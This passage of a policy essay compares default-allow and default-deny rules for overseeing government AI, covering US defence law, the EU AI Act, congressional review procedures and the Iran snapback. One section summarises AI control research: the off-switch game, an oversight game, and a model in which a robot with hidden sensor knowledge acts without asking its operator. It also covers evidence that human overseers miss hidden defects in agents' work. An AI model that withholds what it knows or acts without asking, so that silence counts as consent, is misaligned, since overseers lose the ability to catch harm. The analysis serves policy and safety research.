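The notice rule already in law is much weaker. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, section 1061 of the U.S. defence act for 2026, gives the Pentagon 30 days after waiving the directive to tell the defence committees. The military could therefore use a weapon for weeks before any committee member learned that it had waived the weapon's review.

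The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update if it extends a waiver past that period, and suggest that Congress require one. A separate law requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but they warn that these reports might not include waivers from earlier years.

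Section 1061 also covers "any successor directive", so the rewrite the president ordered will not by itself end the duty to notify Congress. But if the new directive dropped the senior review, the Pentagon would have no review to waive and Congress would receive no notices.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law, and it is unusual in stating outright what some silences mean. It also contains default-deny rules.

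Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, national law must allow the use, and Article 5(3) requires police to first get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The ban and its exceptions have applied since February 2025.

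In an urgent case, the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision.

Under Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act, the default for live facial recognition by police depends on how the case began. Normally, police can't start until a judge approves, so an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal. But suppose they start scanning a train station in an emergency, file their request an hour later and hear nothing for a week. The Act requires them to stop if the judge refuses, but not while the request is unanswered. They would still have to show that the use was necessary, and national rules may set a deadline, since the Act leaves the detailed procedure to member states. If those rules don't set one, the urgent procedure comes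 close to default-allow until the judge answers.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems for policing, migration control and public benefits. The developer, which can be a company or a public body, sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Under Article 60(4)(b), if the authority has not answered within 30 days, the test and the plan count as approved. Where national law does not provide for tacit approval, the developer must wait for explicit approval.

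A test with the same plan could therefore begin on day 31 in one country and remain blocked in the country next door. Where tacit approval applies, the authority can still inspect the test and, like a Minnesota licensing agency, suspend or end it if the developer breaks the conditions. The approval covers only a test, which normally lasts no more than six months.

Article 46 has two stages with different defaults. High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone may use them. In the first stage, the national authority can allow a system to be used during the assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security. This stage is default-deny, although police and civil protection bodies can start using a system in an emergency and request authorisation afterwards.

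The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about the authorisation. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. An objection leads to consultations, after which the Commission decides whether the authority must withdraw its permission. Silence has less effect here than under Article 60, because one regulator has already reviewed and approved the system. The authority need not share sensitive operational data from the police, so the other governments may have to decide whether to object without knowing much about how the police use the system.

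Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 46 and 60 were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, developers have little need for the exemption in Article 46.

### Pressure on officials who say no

A government can also keep the default unchanged but make it harder for officials to refuse or delay requests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has done this twice in 2026.

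The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January set up a Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive internal requirements not set by statute. It also requires officials to report denials of data access within seven days. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

An official can still refuse to share data, and a team that gets no answer still has no data. But refusals, unlike approvals, now go to someone more senior, who has instructions to favour speed. A rule about denials also leaves a loophole, since an official who never answers has arguably not denied anything. The board affects internal approval rules more directly, because it may be able to waive the need for an answer if a default-deny rule exists only in Pentagon policy. This is another reason it matters whether Congress puts Directive 3000.09 into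 a statute.

Hegseth's second memo, dated 5 November, also addresses unanswered requests, in this case to use counter-drone weapons, only some of which rely on AI. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's defences against drones. An unanswered request still doesn't give anyone permission to fire. Vincent describes no equivalent requirement to record the risks of approving a request too quickly.

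The memo has some justification, because drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and commanders who can't get an answer may be unable to protect their base. It would be more balanced if officials also had to record approvals that led to accidents. The memo is too recent for anyone to know whether officials have become quicker, more careless or both.

In the defence act for 2026, Congress set mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-based software for the Pentagon, which presumably includes some AI services. The Congressional Research Service mentions no consequence for missing a deadline. If there is none, the act leaves the default unchanged, and software remains unauthorised if the deadline passes without a decision.

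The same act requires a Pentagon team to develop procedures for reviewing and approving proposed uses of AI models. Basumallik and colleagues report that the team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework, and that Congress left many of its requirements open to interpretation. The team may therefore have to choose a default itself.

Officials can also plan for the possibility that an overseer won't answer. The Pentagon wants new powers from Congress for its Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent notes that creating such a command requires a statute. The project's leaders nevertheless wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary can delegate only powers he already has, so this isn't deemed approval. But the broader those powers are, the less Congress can prevent by not legislating.

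### How the rules compare

None of the default-deny rules above provides for deemed refusal, as New South Wales does for building applications. An unanswered request stays pending, like an Indian state bill that the governor hasn't decided on. Requesters inside the executive branch can often ask a superior for a waiver. Being left without an answer is harsher for a president who needs a statute from Congress, because no court could order Congress to vote.

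The table lists rules from the same text separately when silence has different effects under them. "Pending" means the requester still lacks permission and has no deemed refusal to appeal.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who asks, and who answers | Time limit | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Protected Use Cases | Proposal | The president asks Congress | None | Pending, and the ban continues |
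| S. 4656, autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Bill | The defense secretary asks Congress | 30 days to introduce a resolution and 20 for the committee, but none for starting the final debate | Pending, and the ban continues |
| S. 4656, high-consequence AI | Bill | Pentagon staff ask a senior official | None | Pending |
| Directive 3000.09 | Policy, with a rewrite overdue | Weapon developers ask three senior officials at each stage | None in the approval requirement | Pending, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
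| AI Guardrails Act, autonomous weapons | Bill | The defense secretary decides alone | Notice to Congress within 5 days after a waiver | Congress's silence has no effect |
| AI Guardrails Act, nuclear launch and domestic tracking | Bill | Only Congress could lift the bans | None | The bans continue |
| Memo M-25-21 | Policy | Agency staff ask their chief AI officer for a waiver | None | The minimum practices still apply |
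| AI Act, Article 5(3), normal procedure | Law | Police ask a judge or independent authority | None in the Act | Pending |
| AI Act, Article 5(3), urgent procedure | Law | The same | Police must ask within 24 hours of starting | Use can apparently continue until refusal, unless national law sets a limit |
| S. 4656, notice of new categories | Bill | The defense secretary notifies two committees | 15 days before use, or 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances | Waiting period with no power to block, or notice after the fact |
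| Defence act for 2026, section 1061 | Law | The defense secretary notifies the defence committees | 30 days after a waiver | Notice with no power to block |
| AI Act, Article 60(4)(b) | Law | Developers ask a national authority | 30 days | Deemed approval with a limited power to stop the test, or pending where national law has no tacit approval |
| AI Act, Article 46, objections | Law | A national authority informs the Commission and other member states | 15 days | The authorisation counts as justified |
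| Pentagon AI strategy, access to data | Policy | Pentagon staff ask the officials who hold the data | Denials reported within 7 days | Pending |
| Counter-drone memo | Policy | Military officials ask whoever must approve the weapon's use | None reported | Pending, but the delay goes on record as a "risk of inaction" |

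## How the default decides who has to act

Answering a request takes work and can make enemies. Under default-allow, the people who object have to answer, and under default-deny, the people in favour do. A small model shows when this changes the outcome.

### The cost of answering

Suppose an overseer values a request at v, which is positive if the overseer thinks the agency should go ahead and negative if the request would do harm. If the agency doesn't go ahead, the overseer gets 0. Giving any answer subtracts c, the burden of acting, from what the overseer gets, while staying silent subtracts nothing. This burden covers staff time, the trouble of getting members together and the risk of blame.

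Under default-allow, the overseer gets v by staying silent and −c by blocking the request, so the overseer blocks it only if v is below −c. Under default-deny, the overseer gets 0 by staying silent and v − c by approving the request, so the overseer approves it only if v is above c.

Suppose the overseer values the effort of stopping or approving a request at c = 10. A request worth −6 goes ahead under default-allow because the harm is smaller than the effort of stopping it, and a request worth +6 fails under default-deny because the benefit is smaller than the effort of approving it. If a request is worth −20 or +20, the overseer will act when the default is wrong, so the outcome is the same under either rule. The default therefore decides only the requests worth between −c and c. If request values are spread evenly from −100 to 100, that is 10% of requests, and doubling c to 20 makes it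 20%.

Anyone who can raise c can therefore increase the number of requests settled by default. Under default-allow, the fictional fraud agency gains by sending its board a 900-page file just before Christmas with the purchase records in an annex. Under default-deny, the same file hurts the agency, because a board that gives up reading won't approve the request. The agency then has a reason to write clearly, while the system's opponents have a reason to raise c, for instance by threatening a public campaign against any member who votes yes.

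The people who design an AI system also influence how hard its steps are to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone supervising an agent has to follow a large, mixed stream of information, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences, often while using the agent for their own work. The paper also criticises developers for building agents that present their processing on the agent's terms. The fraud agency's contractor would have this influence if it designed the screen on which officials approve each step.

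A superior can also penalize silence. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo does this by making officials record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". If the penalty is s, an official under default-deny approves when v − c is greater than −s, or equivalently when v is greater than c − s. With c at 10 and s at 15, the official approves anything worth more than −5, including some requests the official thinks are harmful.

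### Five members and three votes

The fraud board needs three votes to approve or deny a request. Suppose each of its five members takes part with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and all five think the system is dangerous. Under default-allow, they stop it only if at least three of them take part. The chance of that is about 68%, so the system goes ahead about 32% of the time even though every member opposes it.

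With only three seats filled, all three members must take part to block the system, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The system now goes ahead about 78% of the time, although every remaining member still opposes it.

The table gives the chance that a unanimous board fails to produce three votes, so the same failure rates apply under default-deny. A system that all five members support stays off 32% of the time, and one that all three members of a depleted board support stays off 78% of the time.

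| Seats filled | Each member takes part 60% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 4 | 52% | 18% | 5% |
| 3 | 78% | 49% | 27% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even at 90% participation, losing two members raises the failure rate from 1% to 27%. An official who controls appointments and wants the fraud system can exploit this under default-allow by leaving seats empty. Under default-deny, the same official needs a working board, and would probably fill it with people who will say yes.

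Part of the problem is that the law requires three votes no matter how many members the board has. If it required a majority of the sitting members, a three-member board would need two votes and, at 60% participation, would fail 35% of the time instead of 78%.

### A thousand requests and time for fifty

If the overseer receives 1,000 requests a year and has time to read 50, the other 950 take effect unread under default-allow and stall under default-deny.

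If 100 of the 1,000 requests are harmful and the overseer chooses what to read at random, about 95 harmful requests take effect under default-allow. None do under default-deny, but about 855 harmless ones stall. Default-deny does less damage overall only if the average harmful request does more than nine times as much harm as the average harmless one does good.

An overseer who can guess from a summary which requests are dangerous will do better than this. Under default-allow, the overseer should read the 50 most suspicious requests, and might stop as many as 50 harmful ones instead of about five. Under default-deny, the overseer does more good by looking for valuable requests that are safe to approve, since the dangerous ones won't go ahead without approval.

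Agencies can also raise the share of requests that go unread by splitting their requests. This helps them under default-allow, but under default-deny it mostly slows their own queue, so they do better to send a few important requests.

### How much silence reveals

When something goes wrong under default-allow, the agency can point out that the board had 14 days to object and didn't. This defence is weaker if the board reads few of the requests it receives.

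Suppose 10% of requests are harmful, and the board reads a random half of all requests and objects to every harmful one it reads. Out of 1,000 requests, it blocks 50 of the 100 harmful ones. Of the 950 unanswered requests, 50, or 5.3%, are harmful, so an unanswered request is about half as likely to be harmful as a request picked at random. If the board reads only 5% of requests, it blocks five, and 95 of the remaining 995 are harmful, so the risk is still 9.5%.

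If a share h of requests is harmful and the board reads a share r, the chance that an unanswered request is harmful is h(1 − r)/(1 − hr). If the board catches only a share d of the harmful requests it reads, rd replaces r. The testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If 10% of requests were harmful, a board that read every request but was no better at spotting harm than those testers would reduce the risk from 10% to 8.8%.

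Overseers may not know how much they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Where oversight failed, participants had run tests and inspected outputs but hadn't produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Participants' rate of finding defects varied a lot from task to task, while their confidence hardly varied. Asking a board how sure it is would therefore be a poor way to estimate d.

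Under default-deny, silence is weak evidence that a system is harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. If a board reads half the requests and approves the harmless ones, it will approve 450. Of the 550 still waiting, 100 are harmful, or 18%, compared with 10% of all requests. But the board has read the request for every system that goes ahead, which is true of only some systems under default-allow.

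The burden of acting makes silence even less informative. Under default-allow, an overseer who reads a request and values it at −6 will stay silent if the burden of acting, c, is 10. Silence after careful reading therefore shows only that the request's value to the overseer, v, isn't below −10.

Researchers who study AI control have made similar models. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot tries to benefit a human but isn't sure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits and she doesn't press the off switch, it goes ahead, so her failure to intervene counts as permission.

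If the human presses the switch exactly when the plan would harm her, the robot never does worse by waiting. Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once gives 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and switching off gives 0. Waiting gives 9 on average, because she stops the plan in every bad case.

Waiting helps only because her choice depends on whether the plan is harmful. If she never presses the switch, waiting gives 4, the same as acting at once. Likewise, waiting for a board that never opens its mail doesn't protect taxpayers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who presses the switch at the wrong time. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. An agency convinced that its overseer is incompetent could use the same argument to ignore the overseer,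 but it may be a poor judge of the overseer's competence.

Pressing the switch carries no penalty in this game. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a penalty for oversight and has the human and the AI play repeatedly. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. If the AI asks and the human trusts it, the action goes ahead, so this is default-allow too. If the AI doesn't ask, the human can't stop it. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the human is never worse off when the AI gains from acting more independently. They also trained two language models to play the two roles in simulated tasks, and the pair committed fewer safety violations.

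Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as instructions for designers, who can choose an AI's rewards. A legislature has much less control over what the fraud agency wants. In their result on reaching safety with the least oversight, both players also have the same reward, but an agency and its overseer rarely have the same aims.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that an overseer can let harm through even when oversight takes no time or effort. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the human operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects the plan to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would therefore trust the robot if it asked. The robot expects this,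 so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

The operator's silence reflects what she believed beforehand, since she never inspected the shelf. In Tong's model, this problem disappears if the robot asks only when it has found a hazard and she knows that, because the request is then a warning. The fraud agency must file a request for every system, so the board learns nothing from simply receiving one. The law could recover some of the benefit by requiring the agency to state its worst finding on the first page. That relies on the agency being candid, which is easier to assume of Tong's robot because it shares the operator's goal.

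### Take-it-or-leave-it requests

The calculations so far treat each request as fixed, but the agency writes the request knowing the default, which gives it an advantage. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied the same advantage in votes on public spending. Their typical case is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure to voters. If a majority rejects it, the schools get a fallback budget set by law.

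Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the superintendent's proposal would leave spending at $8 million, the voter will accept up to $12 million. If the fallback is $4 million, the voter will accept up to $16 million to avoid it. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that most voters can be better off if the superintendent may raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then has a less harmful result.

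Oregon later provided a test of this theory. The amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on its spending in 1916, so in many districts the fallback was zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's budget. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence covers one state over a few years, and two of the three researchers had proposed the theory, but the change came from outside the school districts and the result fits the prediction.

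The fraud agency can use the same tactic. Suppose the board values the basic system at +30 and adding purchase records at −20, and c is 5. Under default-deny, the agency can ask only for the combined system, worth +10. The board approves it because the alternative is no system. Under default-allow, the agency can also add location data, which the board values at −14. The total is now −4, and the board doesn't stop it because the loss is smaller than c.

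An agency that knows the board's views can thus lower a request's value to the board to just above c under default-deny and just above −c under default-allow. If c is small, the agency has almost the same power under either default. The board would then gain more from a right to amend requests than from a change of default, since it could approve the basic system and remove the purchase records. Gillibrand's bill would deny senators that right for autonomous weapons.

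### Assumptions that may not hold

The board calculation assumes that members miss votes independently, but they may boycott a meeting together, or the chair may never call one. If all the members turn up 60% of the time and all stay away otherwise, both boards fail 40% of the time, compared with 32% for the five-member board and 78% for the three-member board if absences are independent. So the 78% figure probably exaggerates the damage from empty seats on a board whose members tend to be absent together. Members would also presumably make more effort to turn up for a system they all thought dangerous, unless each expected the others to do the work.

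The burden of acting also varies. It may fall as staff gain experience, and it may be greater for a refusal than for an approval. A politician who wants to be seen standing up to the government may even benefit from acting. An overseer who expects to deal with the same agency for years might take the trouble to block one sloppy request so that the next is clearer.

The share of harmful requests could also change with the default. An agency that learns that nobody reads its requests may send riskier ones, and the 10% used in the calculations would then be too low for default-allow. Romer and Rosenthal's model makes the simplifying assumptions that everyone votes, voters decide independently, the superintendent knows what they want, and there is only one vote, with no deals across issues.

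### The snapback on Iran

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) casts a veto. If the Council can't agree, there are no sanctions.

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) explains that the negotiators feared they wouldn't have the votes to restore sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they reversed the default. Any country in the deal could notify the UN Security Council that it believed another was seriously failing to comply. Under the Council's resolution, the old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief, a mechanism known as the "snapback".

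A single veto, which under the ordinary rule could keep sanctions off Iran, could now bring them back. The same resolution set the opposite default for certain nuclear-related activities. An activity recommended by a commission set up under the deal counted as approved unless the Council adopted a rejection within five working days, so one friendly permanent member could protect it by vetoing the rejection.

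France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of sanctions on Iran in 2025. On 19 September, a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed in the Security Council, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). An attempt to extend the relief failed a week later by the same count (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

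Nobody needed a veto, because each draft fell five votes short. If the vote had instead been on imposing sanctions, and the nine countries that opposed relief had all voted yes, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed the measure. The same 15 countries with the same opinions would have produced the opposite result. This is good evidence that a default decides the outcome when neither side can win a vote. It is little evidence about the burden of acting, since every member attended and gave its position.

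Galbraith also expected the trigger to give its holders bargaining power, and the three European governments did try to use that power. Before the sanctions returned, they offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran didn't do enough to satisfy the three governments. Galbraith had warned that letting a single country use the trigger was hard to reconcile with fair procedure, and recommended a higher threshold for most future resolutions.

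Russia and China then turned to steps that still required agreement. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that they don't recognise the restored sanctions committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The committee approves its reports by consensus, and Russia and China objected to the one the United States proposed in March, according to a June account by Security Council Report (2026). Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the dispute also kept the Council from choosing its committee leaders for 2026, a deadlock that by August had lasted a record eight months.

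In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed another year for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, although 11 Council members voted for it. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) adds that the Secretary-General had proposed members for the panel but never got them approved. The sanctions remain in force, with much less monitoring than the Council planned. An agency could have similar trouble if a board's silence counts as approval of its fraud system but the tax office must still agree to hand over its records.

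### Fines on European governments

The European Union changed a default too, with much less effect. EU rules are meant to keep government deficits below 3% of GDP. If a euro country doesn't correct an excessive deficit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can recommend a fine to the Council, where the member governments vote.

Under reverse qualified majority voting, in place since December 2011, the Commission's recommendation counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of governments (a large majority under the EU's voting rules) rejects it. According to the regulation, the Council's role in sanctions "should be limited" (European Union, 2011). Seng and Biesenbender (2012) predicted that a reversed majority would substantially strengthen the Commission's power to punish governments.

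Ten years later, the Commission had not fined any country for breaking these deficit rules. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, examined the closest cases using documents and 22 interviews with EU and national officials. In 2013, the Commission found that Belgium had not done enough but proposed no fine, partly because the deficits predated the new rules. In 2015, it gave France the benefit of the doubt on borderline figures and allowed it two more years. In 2016, it recommended cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal, although both had clearly missed their targets. Gros (2016), in *The second death of the Stability Pact*, pointed out that a proposed fine would have become final unless two-thirds of the finance ministers opposed it.

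The Commission had a default in its favour and chose not to use it. Officials told Sacher that fines would have added to the two countries' budget problems and that the public would not have understood them. So requesters also have reasons not to act, and the reversal may have strengthened them. When the governments had to approve a fine, the Commission could propose one and let them take the blame. Under the reversed rule, proposing a fine is almost the same as imposing it. Sacher doesn't test this explanation, and the officials interviewed put more weight on their belief that punishment was inappropriate.

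Some governments may have cut their deficits to avoid a fine, so the reversal may have had an effect. But the lack of fines shows that default-allow adds little to the power of a requester who doesn't want to act. The fraud agency does want its system, so it would probably use a favourable default as readily as the three European governments used the snapback.

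## Congress as overseer: disapproval windows, approval requirements and time limits

When Congress is the overseer, the default also changes how many votes objectors need, because the president can veto a disapproval. The fictional fraud board needs three votes whatever the default is.

Suppose the president supports an action and every member of Congress votes. Under default-allow, the action goes ahead unless Congress passes a law against it. Opponents need enough votes to override a veto, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can protect the action. Under default-deny, the action needs a law approving it, so 51 senators or 218 representatives can block it. If 60 senators and 280 representatives opposed an AI system, it would therefore go ahead under default-allow but not under default-deny.

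### Filibusters and fast tracks

Senate procedure changes these numbers. Senators can filibuster an ordinary bill by keeping debate open to prevent a final vote. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block an approval bill that the other 59 support. The House has no filibuster, but the Speaker can usually keep a bill off the floor even if most members would vote for it (Anderson, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, 2026).

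Some laws avoid these obstacles with a fast track, like the one in Gillibrand's bill, that lets a simple majority pass a measure. But the Constitution lets each house make its own rules, so, as Anderson notes, either house can set a fast track aside.

The table applies when the president supports the action, every member votes, and the vice president breaks any Senate tie in the president's favour.

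| Rule | Who can stop the action | Who can make sure it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval by law, with or without a fast track | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| Approval by law, ordinary procedure | 41 senators or 218 representatives, and usually the Speaker | 60 senators and 218 representatives |
| Approval by law, fast track | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 50 senators and 218 representatives |
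| Veto by either house, as used before 1983 | 51 senators or 218 representatives | 50 senators and 218 representatives |

A fast track does little for objectors under default-allow. It lets 51 senators and 218 representatives pass a disapproval that the president must veto publicly, but the action still stands after the veto. Under default-deny, a fast track prevents 41 senators or the Speaker from blocking a request. Approval would therefore be harder to get under O'Keefe's scheme, which relies on an ordinary bill, than under Gillibrand's fast-tracked resolution on autonomous weapons.

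Congress also needs fewer votes to disapprove an action when the president opposes it, usually because a predecessor from the other party took it. The president will then sign the disapproval, so a simple majority of each house is enough if fast-track rules protect the measure from a filibuster.

### Fifty years of reorganisation plans

Objectors needed as many votes to stop an action under the one-house veto as they do under fast-tracked approval. The rules differed only in which side had to win a vote. In 1984, Congress switched from the one-house veto to fast-tracked approval for the president's plans to reorganise the executive branch, which makes these plans the closest thing to a natural experiment on defaults in Congress.

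Presidents used the plans to move, merge and create agencies. Many plans made minor changes, but others created the Environmental Protection Agency (1970) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (1978), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). Under most versions of the authority, a plan took effect after a set period, typically 60 days, unless Congress rejected it. President Hoover had offered Congress this veto in 1932 in return for broad power to reorganise, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to oversight after *Chadha*.

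The totals below add up the counts in the Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *Presidential Reorganization Authority*. They leave out the changes Franklin Roosevelt made under a 1933 law. Congress could stop those changes only by passing another law.

| Years of the authority | What it took to reject a plan | Submitted | Took effect | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932–33 | A vote of either house | 11 | 0 | 11 |
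| 1939–41 and 1945–47 | A vote of both houses | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 1949–73 and 1977–81 | A vote of either house | 103 | 84 | 19 |
| November–December 1984 | Nothing, because plans needed approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hoover's 11 failures are a special case. He sent his plans to Congress in December 1932, after he had lost the election, and a House committee was reluctant to bind his successor. Even his budget director thought it would be unwise to make the changes just before a new president took office. Excluding those 11, 93 of 115 plans (81%) took effect.

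The default may not explain that success rate, because presidents could choose what to send and presumably held back plans that would have lost. When Congress changed the rule so that one house could reject a plan instead of both, rejection became easier, yet the share of rejected plans fell from 25% to 18%. The 25% comes from only 12 plans, so the fall may be chance. Presidents may also have become more careful, or Congress may have left them less to propose.

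Congress narrowed the authority over time. In 1964 it stopped presidents from using plans to create or abolish whole departments, in 1971 it limited each plan to one subject, and in 1977 it protected statutory programmes from abolition. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Reorganization Authority* (2001) attributes such limits to what majorities in Congress saw as White House abuses. It also reports that presidents submitted some plans that would arguably have failed as ordinary bills. If so, the procedure changed outcomes, though a fast vote and a ban on amendments may have helped those plans as much as the default did.

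Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House committee responsible for the plans, wanted Congress to vote on every one. In 1977 he partly succeeded. A plan still took effect unless one house rejected it, but the chairmen of two committees now had to introduce a disapproval resolution for each plan. Any member could bring that resolution to the floor once the committee had reported or 45 days had passed. President Carter submitted ten plans under this rule, and all ten took effect after Congress defeated the disapproval resolutions.

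Carter's plans therefore survived because Congress voted on them, not because it failed to act. A Congress willing to reject ten disapproval resolutions would probably have passed ten approval resolutions, at least under a fast-track procedure. The default seems to have made little difference once Congress had to vote anyway, although none of these plans proposed a major reorganisation.

After *Chadha* made the one-house veto unconstitutional, Congress rewrote the law so that a reorganisation plan needed a joint resolution of approval. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later the chief justice, wrote in April 1983 that the change would make it "much more difficult for a President" to achieve a reorganisation. His memo is in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Reorganization Authorization* (1983), along with draft testimony by a more hopeful administration official, who thought the new procedure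 would work as long as each house actually voted on each plan. The official counted on Brooks to keep bringing plans to the House floor.

Nobody found out who was right, because Reagan submitted no plans under the law. He signed it on 8 November 1984, just after an election, and never asked for a renewal when the authority expired on 31 December.

A count of zero from 53 days is almost no evidence of how often Congress would have approved a plan. Presidents had also stopped using plans before the switch. The last plan dated from 1980, the old authority had lapsed in April 1981, and Reagan had never made renewal a priority. The 1983 bill would also have stopped presidents from creating free-standing agencies by plan, so a longer trial would have mixed the effects of the new default and the narrower powers.

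Later presidents still wanted the authority back. In 2012, President Obama asked Congress to renew it so he could merge six business and trade agencies. Bills introduced in 2025 would also have revived it, but none of these proposals had become law by December 2025. Since any new plan would need Congress's approval, the requests suggest that presidents value a guaranteed vote even when congressional inaction would block their plans.

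### The window for disapproving regulations

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies default-allow to federal regulations. Agencies must send new rules to Congress. For 60 legislative days, roughly the days on which it sits, Congress can use a fast track to pass a joint resolution of disapproval by a simple majority of each house. If the president signs the resolution, the rule is void and the agency may not issue a similar one. Agencies finish thousands of rules a year, so nearly all take effect without a vote in Congress.

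By 11 December 2025, presidents had signed 42 disapproval resolutions and vetoed 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. George W. Bush signed one, Obama signed none, Trump signed 16 in his first term, Biden signed three, and Trump signed 22 more in 2025. Obama vetoed five, Trump vetoed one, and Biden vetoed 11.

At least 40 of the 42 disapprovals came during a president's first year in office, after the White House had changed parties. A new president will readily sign disapprovals of the other party's regulations, and because only working days count toward the window, rules from the last weeks of one presidency are still open to disapproval early in the next. A president whose own agency wrote the rule will normally veto the disapproval, and 34 senators are then enough to sustain the veto.

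If Congress reviewed government AI this way, it would rarely overrule the administration using the system. Its best chance would come after an election, but an agency could have run a fraud-detection system for years by then. The disapproval window would usually have closed, except for systems the outgoing administration started using near the end of its term.

Deciding when the review clock starts has also become a source of power. Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, reports that the Trump administration submitted Biden-era decisions that nobody had treated as rules, including plans for managing public land, to Congress so that it could overturn them. Congress also overturned federal waivers that had let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards, although both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had advised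 that the waivers weren't rules.

Republicans defend the practice by arguing that the Biden administration should have sent these decisions to Congress. They have a point, since an agency that never gives notice shouldn't benefit from a deadline. But the practice lets a later administration choose which of its predecessor's decisions to expose to disapproval. A law on government AI could avoid this by requiring notice and listing the events that start the disapproval window, such as the first use of a system on real people's records.

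Congress continued to use the act in 2026. In February, Republicans were working on several more disapprovals, including one to lift a ban on new mining near the Boundary Waters wilderness in Minnesota. On 2 December, the Senate's floor list included a resolution against a federal environmental rule on California's pollution standards for ships at berth, Newsroom America reported.

The Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) says the act may soon take on a different role. Democrats could pass resolutions disapproving Trump's rules and make him veto those resolutions, as Republicans did to Biden. That would put the president's position on record, but the rules would remain in force.

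### What an approval requirement for regulations would do

The REINS Act, a bill that Republicans have introduced repeatedly since 2009, would reverse the default for major rules, broadly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. A major rule could take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it within about 70 working days. In an emergency, the president could put a rule into effect without approval for a single 90-day period. The House has passed versions of the bill more than once, but the Senate has never passed one.

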